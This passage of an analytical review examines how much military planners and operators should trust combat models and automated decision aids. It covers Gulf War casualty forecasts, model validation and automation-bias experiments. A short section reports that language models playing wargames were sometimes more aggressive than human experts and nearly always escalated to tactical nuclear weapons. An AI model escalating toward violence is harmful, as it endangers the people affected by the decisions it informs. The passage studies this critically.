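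As a remedy, they proposed an Office of Military Science to sponsor experiments, historical research and comparisons between models. They also wanted systematic interviews with experienced officers. They wanted to separate "research models", which record what people know and dispute about combat, from simpler "application models" for particular decisions. They did not want a central office to certify models, because they expected this to produce "bureaucratic mischief".

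In 2017 the Dupuy Institute argued that the Pentagon's models had the same weaknesses as in the 1990s and were rarely, if ever, rigorously validated. The institute carries on the work of Trevor Dupuy, who built a rival model from historical data, so it is not neutral. It also got some facts wrong, and corrected its account after a developer of one simulation wrote in to say that the simulation did not use Lanchester's equations.

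### Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, officials and academics estimated what it would cost the United States to drive the Iraqis out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* collects the main estimates:

| Forecast | Basis | Losses forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, as the press reported in September 1990 | Reportedly Pentagon computer models | 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded |
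| Barry Posen, November | Casualty rates in Normandy and in Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 4,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| Joshua Epstein, December | His own combat model | 3,000 to 16,000 casualties, with 1,049 to 4,136 killed |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | A qualitative comparison of the two armies | Fewer than 1,000 killed |
| US Army Personnel Command, mid-February | Not stated | 20,000 casualties in the first five days |

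The United States had about 150 people killed in action and about 470 wounded, so the official estimates were 30 to 50 times too high. The institute's 2017 article exaggerates the error as "several orders of magnitude". Epstein's lowest estimate of deaths, which he did not round, was about seven times too high.

Two things partly excuse the errors in the official casualty forecasts. The early forecasts probably assumed a frontal attack on Kuwait by a single army corps, whereas the actual campaign began with more than five weeks of bombing, followed by a two-corps attack around the Iraqi flank. The forecasts may also have helped reduce casualties, since concern about losses was one reason the Bush administration approved the flanking plan. If an alarming forecast led planners to choose a better plan, they did not clearly rely too much on the model.

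The second excuse is that personnel and medical staff may not have been giving their best guess. Having too few hospital beds is much worse than having too many, so it makes sense to prepare for more casualties than are likely. Problems arise when newspapers report such a figure as a prediction.

Neither excuse fully applies to the estimate of 20,000 casualties in five days, because the Personnel Command was still using it in mid-February, after the plan had changed and the bombing had gone on for about four weeks. Davis and Blumenthal add that in November 1990 most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive, when the question was how to attack.

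Mearsheimer's forecast came closest, and the press noticed. He did not foresee the long air campaign either, but he judged correctly that the Iraqi army was much worse than its opponents. One war is too little evidence to show that judgement beats models, because when several people publish forecasts, somebody has to come closest. His success does suggest that the gap in quality between the two armies was an important input. That gap corresponds to the effectiveness ratio in Lanchester's equations, so a model with a realistic figure for it might also have done well.

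### Refighting old battles

Simulating a past war is a fairer test, because the modeller can enter the forces that actually fought. The best-known success is a 1954 study of Iwo Jima, in which J. H. Engel showed that Lanchester's theory could closely reproduce the number of American troops left on each day of the battle. But Engel estimated each side's effectiveness from the same battle, so he showed that some values fit, not that anyone could have known them beforehand. GAO notes that many other studies contradict the result, and that Engel warned against treating it as a validation.

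The Dupuy Institute lists nine later tests of Lanchester's equations against historical data, which it calls separate and independent. By its account, none of them could establish the square law, and none really established the linear law. Judging by their titles, however, seven of the tests use the battle of Kursk, the Ardennes campaign or both, and all nine used data that the institute or its predecessors had compiled. The evidence against the equations is therefore good for two large battles of the Second World War but weaker for other combat.

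Lanchester wrote that the square law applied "broadly, if imperfectly, to military operations", though special conditions on land could sometimes suspend or mask it. The Dupuy Institute quotes this passage elsewhere, but its 2017 article overstates his scepticism by reporting that he did not think his equations applied to ground combat.

More elaborate models can fit history better. Davis and Blumenthal report that the raw ratio of forces has borne no relationship to who won battles, but that the outcomes make sense once a model adjusts for terrain, preparation, organisation and training. Some of those values become known only after the battle, so they conclude that such models are sometimes better at describing the past than at predicting reliably.

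The US Army seems to test its campaign models against at least one real war. A commenter on the 2017 article, writing as one of the Army's analysts, says that since 2007 they have checked the models by replicating the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is much better than no test, but the invasion was a quick, one-sided victory, and a model that reproduces it could still be badly wrong about a long war between equals.

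### Iraq and Afghanistan

The occupations that followed brought analysts closer to the people who used their work. RAND's *Modeling, Simulation, and Operations Analysis in Afghanistan and Iraq* examines analysts' support for force protection, logistics, campaign assessment and force structuring. From 2004, analysts from IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, helped set up a system for managing data on roadside bombs in Iraq. Later IDA analysts spent up to a year there studying the threat.

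Supply and bombing are good subjects for analysis because the questions are narrow and the results are known quickly. If an analyst says that one road is more dangerous for convoys than another, the commander will have a fair idea within weeks whether that was right, and can adjust how much to trust the next recommendation.

Assessing a whole campaign is much harder. A fall in attacks might mean that the insurgents are losing, that they are waiting, or that they already control the district and have no one left to attack. A model that turns such counts into a measure of progress depends on a theory of the war, and commanders usually disagree about that theory. Commanders who relied on the bomb analysis and ignored the campaign scores probably judged fairly well how much to trust each.

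### Using a model to explore

Modellers reply that prediction was never the purpose of these simulations. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991), James Hodges, then at RAND, lists uses that do not require a model to be accurate, including keeping track of data, training people and prompting ideas. A 2007 RAND study of analysis methods says that reliable prediction is "often simply not in the cards" and recommends looking for strategies that hold up under many different assumptions. It also recommends using human war games and expert judgement alongside computer models.

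Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, propose labels such as "valid for exploratory analysis" for models that are unsuitable for forecasting. They want analysts to vary the uncertain inputs together. Lanchester's example shows why. If the smaller side's 800 units are each 1.4 times as effective, the larger side of 1,000 wins with 322 left. The larger side still wins if the true figure is 1.5, or if only 950 of its units arrive in time, which leaves it with 81. It loses if both happen, so an analyst who tested the assumptions one at a time would have wrongly called the plan safe.

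A model whose absolute numbers are wrong can still be relied on to compare options only if its errors affect the options equally. Suppose an army can have either 25 per cent more units or units that are 40 per cent more effective. Under Lanchester's linear law, the extra units add 25 per cent to its strength and the better units add 40 per cent. Under the square law, the extra units add 56 per cent and become the better choice. The ranking depends on which law the model assumes, so a planner who trusts only the ranking is still relying on the model's weakest assumption.

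Hodges's list includes a safer use, the a fortiori argument. The analyst sets every doubtful input to the value least favorable to the preferred conclusion and checks whether the conclusion still holds. If a force wins in the model even with the enemy's effectiveness at the highest figure anyone thinks credible, the planner doesn't need to know the true figure. The argument still depends on the equations being roughly right, and many real choices are too close for it to work.

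Analysts can also decline to use a computer model. When RAND studied a possible Russian invasion of the Baltic states in 2016, its researchers used a paper map with hexagons and counters. They said existing computer models were ill-suited to a campaign in which scattered forces would manoeuvre across open country. The Dupuy Institute notes that RAND's own campaign model moves armies along fixed links between places, and suspects that it would have included very few links in Estonia. The paper game had not been validated either, and its combat tables drew partly on Lanchester and other models, but the players could see its rules.

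### Verification, validation and accreditation

The armed forces' formal procedure for approving a model includes verification as well as validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the program does what its designer intended. In the first Lanchester example, verification would confirm that the program gives 600 survivors, and validation would check whether real battles go that way. Verification should have caught the air support that cancelled itself out, whereas taking casualty rates from Okinawa for a war in Germany was a failure of validation.

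Davis (1992), in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Military Simulations*, argues that the data need checking as well as the equations, since much of a modern model's content is in its database. He wants accreditation to work as advice. The people overseeing a study would say which conclusions the analysts should not attempt and which assumptions they must vary explicitly for the reader, and would consider whether the team was competent. This would tell a user much more than simple approval would. Davis puts the cost of the whole procedure at up to 20 per cent of the cost of developing the model.

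The Pentagon has had department-wide rules for validating models since the 1990s, including a requirement to accredit those that support its main decision-making bodies. The current instruction (DoD, 2024) took effect in September 2024 and replaced one from 2009. A manual issued that December, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoD, 2024), covers simulations that testers use to assess new weapons, including in live-fire tests. Such rules are easiest to apply in weapons testing because testers can compare a simulation with some real missile firings, whereas no such comparison is possible for a war over Taiwan.

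The Dupuy Institute's *Do Senior Decisionmakers Understand the Models and Analyses That Guide Their Choices?* recounts how John Scales, a retired brigadier general, found serious errors in an officially approved model. He was using the model, which the Army's training command had approved, to work on decisions about the Army's structure. In it, radars that located enemy artillery performed extremely well, while reconnaissance teams hidden behind enemy lines were useless. Scales examined the code and data and found that the program classed the hidden teams as infantry, so they opened fire on any enemy who came within range and were killed. The radars could not be destroyed because someone had entered their vulnerable area as zero.

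When he raised this, the senior analyst told him, "If we let the Firefinders [the radars] be killed, the model results are uninteresting." Without the radars, the American side always lost badly, whatever weapons it had. This account is one man's recollection of events more than twenty years earlier. People say rough models are useful for comparisons like the one between radars and reconnaissance teams, but here the assumption that the radars could not be killed determined the result in advance.

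Some organisations rate a model's credibility on a scale instead of giving it a single stamp of approval. NASA's standard for models and simulations, first issued in 2008, rates credibility from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including verification, validation, input data quality, the uncertainty and robustness of the results, the model's history of use and the qualifications of the people running it. A high score for verification and a low one for validation mean that the program works but nobody knows whether it resembles reality. Most theatre-level combat models would probably score this way. The scale gives no guidance on how much to rely on a model with a given score, and averaging the eight scores would hide the low one for validation.

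### How users come to believe a model

Few commanders read validation reports, and much of their trust in models has other sources. One is face validity, meaning that the results look plausible to people who know the subject. Checking for plausibility catches absurd results, but it would not have caught the Gulf War estimates, because most published forecasts were also in the thousands and officials did not think a figure of 20,000 was impossible, though it shocked the public. It also leads experts to doubt a model when the model is right and they are wrong, which is when the model would be most useful.

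Yilmaz and Liu (2020), in *Model credibility revisited*, argue that people who know a subject examine a model of it more rigorously, while those who don't are likely to find it credible. If so, a general with long experience of tank warfare might question a tank model closely but accept a model of cyber attacks. Familiarity with the model itself can help, because users who know when it goes wrong may be willing to keep using it in other cases. The paper offers a theory of trust and doesn't test it on commanders. A realistic display may also make a model more credible without making it more accurate.

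Users also judge the modeller. *Facets of Trust in Simulation Studies* (Harper, Mustafee and Yearworth, 2020) reviews work on civilian simulations and describes trust as a relationship between the user, the modeller and the model. It cites a study of models in policy-making which found that the modeller's reputation and users' involvement in building the model affected whether they accepted it. Judging the modeller is often reasonable, because an official who can't follow the equations may still be able to tell whether an analyst has been honest about past mistakes. But a reputation earned on logistics models is little evidence of the quality of a model of insurgency, and people who helped to build a model may judge it too leniently.

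The same review shows that over-reliance is not the usual complaint about simulations in civilian life. In one survey of healthcare simulations, only 14 per cent of the studies reported that the results had been put into practice, and for supply chains the figure was 28 per cent. Some of the other studies were presumably academic exercises or appeared before anyone had time to act, but many modellers still find that their work is mostly ignored.

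Naugle, Sweitzer and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, propose in *Trusted Simulation* that modellers aim for calibrated trust, so that users know a model's strengths and weaknesses well enough to decide when to use it. Accuracy would be one criterion for a good model, alongside robustness, relevance to the user's problem, transparency, bias, ease of use, the model's reputation and users' involvement in building it.

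This idea is attractive, and it would have helped Scales, who had to discover the indestructible radars himself. But some items on the list can increase trust without making it better calibrated. Naugle and colleagues say that involving users greatly improves their trust in a model and their willingness to use it, which helps only if they trusted it too little before. The proposal also needs a test. Researchers could show planners a model's results for historical battles, ask which they would rely on, and then reveal what happened. The model would pass if planners relied on it where it was right and rejected it where it was wrong. No one could know in advance whether planners would judge the model as well in a future war.

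### Language models as players and umpires

Since about 2023, researchers have tried using language models in wargames, either as players or as the umpire, deciding what happens after each move. A language model can play the same crisis a thousand times overnight, while human games are slow and need busy experts.

The most useful studies put people and models through the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the responses of 214 national-security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating teams of players. The broad pattern of responses was similar, but the models differed from the experts on individual actions and could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference, which is a serious failing if the game is meant to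 show how a particular kind of leader would behave.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had more recent models play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, and nearly all the games escalated to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Without human teams playing the same game, it is hard to know whether this result reflects the models or the scenario and its rules.

Even a perfect match with human players would show only that a language model is a cheap substitute for experts in a wargame, not that it predicts what leaders would do in a real crisis. The experts are themselves standing in for presidents and generals, they know that nobody will die, and researchers have very few real crises with which to compare their decisions. The same problem arises when a language model acts as umpire. If experienced officers learned from games in which attacks always failed without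 a big advantage in numbers, a model whose rulings agree with theirs will reproduce the games' error.

Running the game a thousand times doesn't solve this. The spread of results shows how much one language model varies, and a model that is too aggressive will be too aggressive in most of the games. Replaying past crises is also a poor test, because the model's training text describes how crises such as the Cuban missile crisis ended. A fair test would need crises that began after the training data ended, with the model's moves recorded before anyone knew the outcome.

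## Laboratory experiments on simulated missions

In a laboratory, researchers can set many people the same task, give only some of them a computer aid, and decide beforehand when the aid will be wrong. Because the researchers know the right answer every time, they can count how often the aid helped or misled people. Real wars don't allow this comparison because they can't be repeated to see whether commanders would have done better without their software.

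### An aid that is usually right

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the standard experiment on errors of omission and commission, which Skitka describes in more detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges for readings in the red zone and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

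There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Type of event | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

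(The "about 6" follows from the totals. Students without the aid received no instructions, so they had nothing to mislead them.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They could have avoided all these errors by glancing at the gauges or the map.

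In the experiment reported in the 1999 article, students with the aid did better over the whole session than those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on the events where the aid failed. The article's abstract says that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events where the aid failed. If a mistake on one of those events did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a routine one, the aid would have done more harm than good. Every button press counted the same in this task, but a ship's crew could reasonably give far more weight than that to missing an unannounced missile.

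A student who ignored the gauges and always followed the aid would have got 88 events right. The students with the aid averaged only 88.7, because they caught some of its failures but made mistakes on about as many routine events.

### Finding soldiers and choosing targets

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students at Cameron University in Oklahoma to decide whether slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. The participants of Dietvorst and colleagues similarly turned against a statistical model that was better than they were.

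Explaining why the aid might err prevented this. Students who received an explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when the aid was poor. Some of the students probably took the explanation as a general excuse for the aid's errors. The common advice to explain a tool's weaknesses to its users may therefore not help them judge when to trust it.

The kind of help that automation gives can also affect how much its failures harm decisions. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, had eighteen people decide which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Some of the automation only organised the information needed for the choice, while three other versions recommended what to do. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. When the aids were right, people decided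 faster than they did without them. At 80 per cent reliability, a failure reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more if the aid recommended an attack than if it only supplied information. At 60 per cent, failures of both kinds of aid reduced accuracy.

The likely reason is that a recommendation lets people skip comparing the options, whereas people given a table of distances have to compare them and may notice a figure that looks wrong. Frequent failures remind people to look for themselves, which may also explain why the difference appeared with the more reliable aid. The study had only eighteen participants, so the exact reliability at which the difference appears shouldn't carry much weight.

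### Random advice on drone strikes

In all of the experiments above, the aid was right more often than not. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested worthless advice. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and a robot agreed or disagreed. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as able to process such images but fallible. It disagreed on half of the twelve trials, regardless of the right answer.

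| | 135 undergraduates, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group did worse than chance on those trials. Most of their first answers were right, so most of the robot's disagreements were wrong. Decisions to fire or withdraw followed the same pattern, and participants went against their first identification in 62 and 67 per cent of cases. Holbrook and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 20 per cent, but this applies only to trials on which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answers, so the loss over all twelve trials was roughly 9 to 12 percentage points.

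The robot's appearance made little difference. A humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same humanoid on a screen, and people still changed their minds 65 per cent of the time when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That seems too much to expect of them. Suppose a participant is right 65 per cent of the time and has an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time and makes independent errors. The adviser will disagree on 38 per cent of trials, or between four and five out of twelve. The random robot disagreed on six. Few people would notice the difference, particularly as nobody told participants which answers had been correct. If the robot had been as good as that adviser, participants would have been right to change their answer whenever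 it disagreed.

Participants over-relied on the robot, because its advice deserved no weight. Their mistake was to assume at the start that an untested machine was skilled, so the experiment provides less evidence about how they would treat a machine they knew to be bad. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more, which suggests that they believed it was competent and weren't just being polite. But the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, and they might have deferred to a confident stranger as well.

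Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. The researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. In both experiments, participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. If the same were true in real operations, bad advice to kill would be somewhat less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

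### Questionnaires and behaviour

Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, although their estimates of its accuracy did not suggest especially high trust. The aid announced 94 per cent of events, and 94 per cent of its instructions were right, but on average the students put both figures at about 82 per cent or slightly lower.

The students' answers to a different question were more closely related to what they did. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors of commission, with a correlation of .66. They answered after the flights, so they may have been describing their behaviour more than explaining it.

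Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, looked for a link between trust and behaviour among serving aviators. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, seventeen aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours completed four trials of about five minutes each. In each trial they handled four computer tasks at once: monitoring a system, dealing with communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to the automation whenever they liked, and received a prompt to do so if their performance slipped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

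Before the trials, the aviators completed a questionnaire on how much they tended to trust automation in general, and after each trial they completed another about the automation they had just used. The two sets of answers were related, but neither predicted how long aviators left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted or whether they accepted the prompts. Their use of the automation depended much more on the task. Out of 68 opportunities for each task, they turned it on unprompted 59 times for resource management and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for communications and 24 times for system monitoring.

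This is good evidence that a single trust score leaves out most of what matters, since the same aviator with the same score used the automation for some tasks and not for others. It is weaker evidence that trust has no effect. In a simple comparison of seventeen people, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so the correlation of .425 between stated trust and agreement in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* would not have been significant in a sample that small. Ranes and colleagues had four trials from each person, which made a relationship easier to detect, but they could still have missed a modest one.

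Professionals in other settings also show a gap between trust and performance. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that controllers performed their main task much worse with imperfect automation than with reliable automation, but their trust ratings did not differ. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* examined aids for soldiers looking for vehicles. The reliability an aid needed in order to help depended on whether it tended to miss vehicles or raise false alarms, how far away the vehicles were, and whether the soldier had to spot a vehicle or identify its type. These factors had much less effect on reported trust, so users may not notice when an aid starts to harm their performance.

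Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that when people report less trust, their reliance does not reliably fall by as much. Only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors, and in that experiment reliance fell less than trust did. The conclusion is plausible, but the review provides only one experiment as evidence for it. Trust and reliance do sometimes change together, as they did when Dzindolet and colleagues explained their aid's errors.

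### What moves reliance

Confidence in one's own answer explains part of the gap. In the first drone experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and the larger this difference, the more often they changed their answers. A questionnaire about the tool alone would not measure people's confidence in themselves. After using imperfect automation, the air traffic controllers felt more confident about working without automation, even though their trust ratings hadn't changed.

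Workload probably matters as well, and a busy operator may use a tool more even while trusting it less. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload (an average rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they didn't). Pearson et al. (2016) had 126 participants choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed, and found that trust in the automation fell as workload rose. These results are compatible because the first concerns what people did and the second concerns how they felt.

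Using the automation improved the aviators' scores but didn't make the work feel any lighter, perhaps because they kept watching it. If so, an army that introduces a tool to relieve its operators may get better results without making them any less tired.

There is less evidence on time pressure than its prominence in military discussions suggests. Skitka's students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it reset, whereas Holbrook's participants could study the final photograph for as long as they wanted. Both groups followed a great deal of bad advice, so people can over-rely on a tool even without a deadline. Neither experiment varied the time available, so they can't show how much a shorter deadline would have increased over-reliance.

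People respond to a tool's reliability, but too weakly. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises earlier work in which people relied less on an aid as it got worse, but might keep relying on it below about 75 per cent reliability, when they would have done better to ignore it. Ranes and colleagues detected no difference in how much aviators used an aid at 70 and at 90 per cent reliability. Five minutes of juggling four tasks gave the aviators little time to notice the difference, and they may have thought either level good enough. The vehicle-search experiments show that no single threshold will suit every aid.

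Before the first visible failure, the user has seen only successes. Dzindolet's evidence suggests that afterwards the user may trust the system too little. For a weapon crew, the first failure could be the only one that matters, but Skitka's figure of 41 per cent is an average over six missed announcements, so it combines the first with later ones that students met after some warning.

### What the laboratory leaves out

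Experiments can establish causes, but only for the factors researchers control. Skitka's students faced the same events with or without the aid, so the extra omissions can be attributed to the aid. Ranes and colleagues set the automation's reliability but let aviators decide when to use it. A 10 per cent increase in use went with about one more point on the task score, but this could partly reflect when, and on which tasks, aviators chose to turn it on. The researchers also did not assign each aviator a level of workload, so the link between workload and accepting prompts is only a correlation too.

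Participants in laboratory experiments lose little by making mistakes. In an experiment with a Naval Research Laboratory co-author, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that participants responded only to how often alarms occurred, not to how the automation behaved. They attribute this to a simple reward scheme with no explicit penalty for trusting the automation. People who could lose something by trusting it might have been more attentive, so some of the apparent automation bias in these studies may be a sensible choice to make little effort.

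The review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not cure it, so the students' complacency can't simply be put down to inexperience. Experiments with students can't reproduce the effects of rank, however. Nobody in these experiments had to contradict a superior, or explain to one why they had overruled an expensive system.

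In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether having a colleague reduces errors. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. However, only one student in each pair could press the buttons, and the other also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. A real crew has practised together and has procedures for challenging a mistake, though the Gettysburg's crew didn't challenge a mistake forcefully enough.

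Failures are also far more common in these experiments than they should be in service. Skitka's aid failed twelve times in just over an hour because the experiment needed failures to measure. At the same rate of events, an aid that failed once in 10,000 events would fail about once every 111 hours on average. People who had waited that long would probably miss a larger share of failures than the students did, unless fear of being killed by a failure kept them alert.

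## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and officers

Most laboratory experiments use students, who have no rank, no training in when they may fire and little prospect of using the tools they test. A few researchers have given similar tasks to cadets and serving officers. They first gave the best documented of these tasks to civilians, and later compared the cadets' results with the civilians' results.

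### Friend or enemy

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then decided whether to change their answer after receiving advice, a task Kahn and colleagues later reused. They had a guide to the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten timed test rounds followed. The identifying features were partly hidden in the first five, and one of them was completely hidden in the last five, which were harder.

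The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right, which made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

All the conditions were about equally likely, so every kind of adviser was right half the time. Since there were only two possible answers, even the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than guessing, but nobody told the participants this. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 pictures out of five right, when guessing would have got 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who was supposed to be well trained.

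Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. The advice was random and right half the time, so it would have contradicted half of their first answers. Assuming that participants rarely changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, they gave way in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements. Holbrook's participants gave way to their robot more often.

Confidence made some difference. People who had got every practice picture wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after advice from the algorithm, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Participants listened most to a human adviser described as well tested, but when the advisers were described as still in testing, they preferred the algorithm.

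### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance to rise and then fall as people learn more about AI. They thought people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who know a little would overestimate both the technology and their own understanding, and those who know a lot would know when to check. They scored each participant on an index that combined two quiz questions about AI, how much the person had heard or read about it, and experience with programming and everyday AI applications.

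The statistical model estimates that a person at the bottom of the index changes 20 per cent of answers after advice from the algorithm. As expected, the rate rises further up the index, to a peak of 25 per cent, and then falls to 16 per cent at the top.

These percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who took only good advice could score the same as someone who took only bad advice, so the curve shows who was most willing to follow the algorithm, but not who relied on it too much. More direct evidence appears in an appendix, where Horowitz and Kahn compared changes that corrected a mistake with changes that spoiled a right answer, among people who had done badly in practice. Corrections rose from about 50 per cent of these changes among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. People with more AI background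 were apparently choosing better, but it is hard to see how knowing about machine learning would help them recognise a tail fin, so they may just have been paying more attention.

It is also unclear how much knowledge counts as "a little". In the raw averages, people changed their answers most when their score was near the average of 0.22. The statistical model, which adjusts for factors such as age and education, puts the peak at about 0.42, although three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The curve is least certain at the highest scores because very few people reached them, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

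### The same task at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment at the United States Military Academy in May 2025. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, offering a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points, and 236 completed the survey. For comparison, they used the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

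There were plausible reasons to expect either group to do worse. Officers feel pressure to decide quickly and may not know enough about the technology to see an algorithm's limits, which could make them rely on it too much. But cadets learn about military technology and expect to depend on it in combat, which gives them a reason to be careful.

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the civilians, and they paid attention to different things:

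| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Adviser an algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Adviser a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates about twice as high, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, and does not explain the difference. The comparisons between conditions are therefore safer to use than the levels.)

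Only the cadets' response to testing was statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues see this response as a sign of calibrated trust, and an army would certainly want it, since an officer who ignores test results has little else by which to judge a new tool. But the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, so cadets who believed the description gained nothing from it. A manufacturer that exaggerated its testing would presumably mislead these cadets more than it would the civilians.

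Neither group treated the algorithm very differently from the human, so these figures are better evidence of how people take advice in general than of how they treat machines.

Overall, the cadets viewed AI no less favourably than the civilians, averaging 0.61 on a trust questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59. They were more positive about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. On matters relevant to the task, the two groups differed most over whether AI is generally more accurate than humans. More civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 points.

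### What the percentages are percentages of

The main result comes from the five easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and rejected its right advice in 44.4 per cent. The figures for civilians were 9.0 and 45.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to bias.

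The paper reports counting only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in total. An algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so it should have advised cadets in about 524 of those rounds and contradicted their first answer in about half of them, or 262.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
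|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with advice from the algorithm, expected from the design | 524 | 1,560 |
| Rounds in which that advice should contradict the first answer | 262 | 780 |
| Rounds that Kahn and colleagues report | 516 | 1,592 |
| Coded as following wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Coded as rejecting right advice | 229 | 718 |

The counts almost certainly include rounds in which the cadets and the algorithm agreed from the start. An algorithm giving random advice would have had to contradict the cadets almost every time for all 516 rounds to be disagreements.

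The published percentages for following wrong advice are too low because they include rounds in which the algorithm was right, about half of the 516. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent. A regression in the same paper, which also uses only those rounds and adjusts for several differences between the groups, predicts almost the same rates: 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). Even these rates may understate how persuasive the algorithm was. The regression covers 870 rounds, probably too many for all of them to be disagreements, so it probably includes rounds in which participants had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and had nothing to change.

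The cadets' advantage survives all this, since they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians on any of these bases.

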